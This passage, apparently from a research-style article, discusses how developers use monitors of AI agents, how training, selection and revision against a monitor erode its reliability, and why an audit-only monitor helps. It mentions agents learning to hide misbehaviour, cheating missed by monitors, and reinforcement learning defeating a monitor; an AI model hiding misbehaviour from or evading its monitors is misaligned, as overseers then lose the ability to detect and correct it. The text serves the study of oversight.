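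Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can tell when light use of a monitor in training has become heavy. Zhou and Tao could tell because they had hidden tests. But a team with a reliable test of behaviour could train on that test instead, and would need the monitor less. Monitors are most valuable where no such test exists, and a team that trains against its only monitor in that situation has no good way to tell when it has gone too far. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered monitoring of its own agents and includes a section on monitoring them without giving them an incentive to hide.

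### Keeping count of a monitor's uses

Ordinary decisions can put optimization pressure on a monitor, so developers need to record every decision that used its output, including those unrelated to training.

| Use of the output | What changes as a result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a training reward | The agent's weights | Number of scores, and KL divergence from the starting model |
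| Choosing a model, prompt or checkpoint | Which candidate survives | Number of candidates |
| Revising a system after alarms | Its code, data or training settings | Number of rounds, and what the team read each time |
| Adjusting the monitor to reduce false alarms | The monitor itself | Number of versions, and the test cases for each |
| Responding to an alarm in real work | The handling of one run | Whether the alarm later led to a change in the agent |

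Changes that reduce a monitor's false alarms can also make it miss real cases. The fourth use is easy to overlook because fewer false alarms look like an improvement. AISI revised a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had found. AISI presented the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Companies can also use monitors meant to catch incidents to measure alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and deployment among the company's measures. A fall in alarms may then count as progress, and if it influences which model a company develops further, the company is also using the monitor to select models.

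It therefore makes sense to keep a second monitor only for audits and never use it in training, selection or revision. Suppose this monitor would catch 80% of the misbehaviour that the first can no longer detect. In the repeated-revision example, a clean audit would then raise the chance that the misbehaviour has really ended from 86% to 97%, or from 38% to 75% for the harder problem. The gain would be much smaller if both monitors missed mostly the same misbehaviour.

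*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used this kind of separation. The training reward came from one frozen monitor and a checker of the results, and the same reward on held-out examples was used to choose the checkpoint. Three other monitors, which had not influenced that choice, then evaluated the checkpoint.

The rule is harder to follow in a company than in an experiment. An audit is useful only if the team acts on a bad result, but each round of revision and retesting makes the next result less reliable. Telling the team only whether it passed or failed slows this loss of reliability, but after enough failures the team needs a new audit monitor. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test its claims about its monitors, such as the claim that they cover every internal use of its agents.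 Such an evaluator could also control the audit monitor and withhold its detailed results from the developers.

A monitor's detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. A monitor that "catches 95% of bad runs" could be one that no model has ever trained against, or one that has already helped to choose the model it now watches. The rate also depends on the test cases. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. Even catching every one of 300 cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of cases of that kind. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is reassuring only about misbehaviour that people notice.

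The optimization pressure on a monitor is harder to specify than the test cases. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) asks how a developer could use monitoring to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Enough reinforcement learning can defeat a monitor, so the developer would have to estimate how much that takes and whether the model's own training included a comparable amount. Schulz calls a rigorous comparison of the two an open problem. Researchers can report the pressure in a laboratory test as a number of training steps, but a real model's history may also include discarded checkpoints and years of fixes for problems its monitors flagged.
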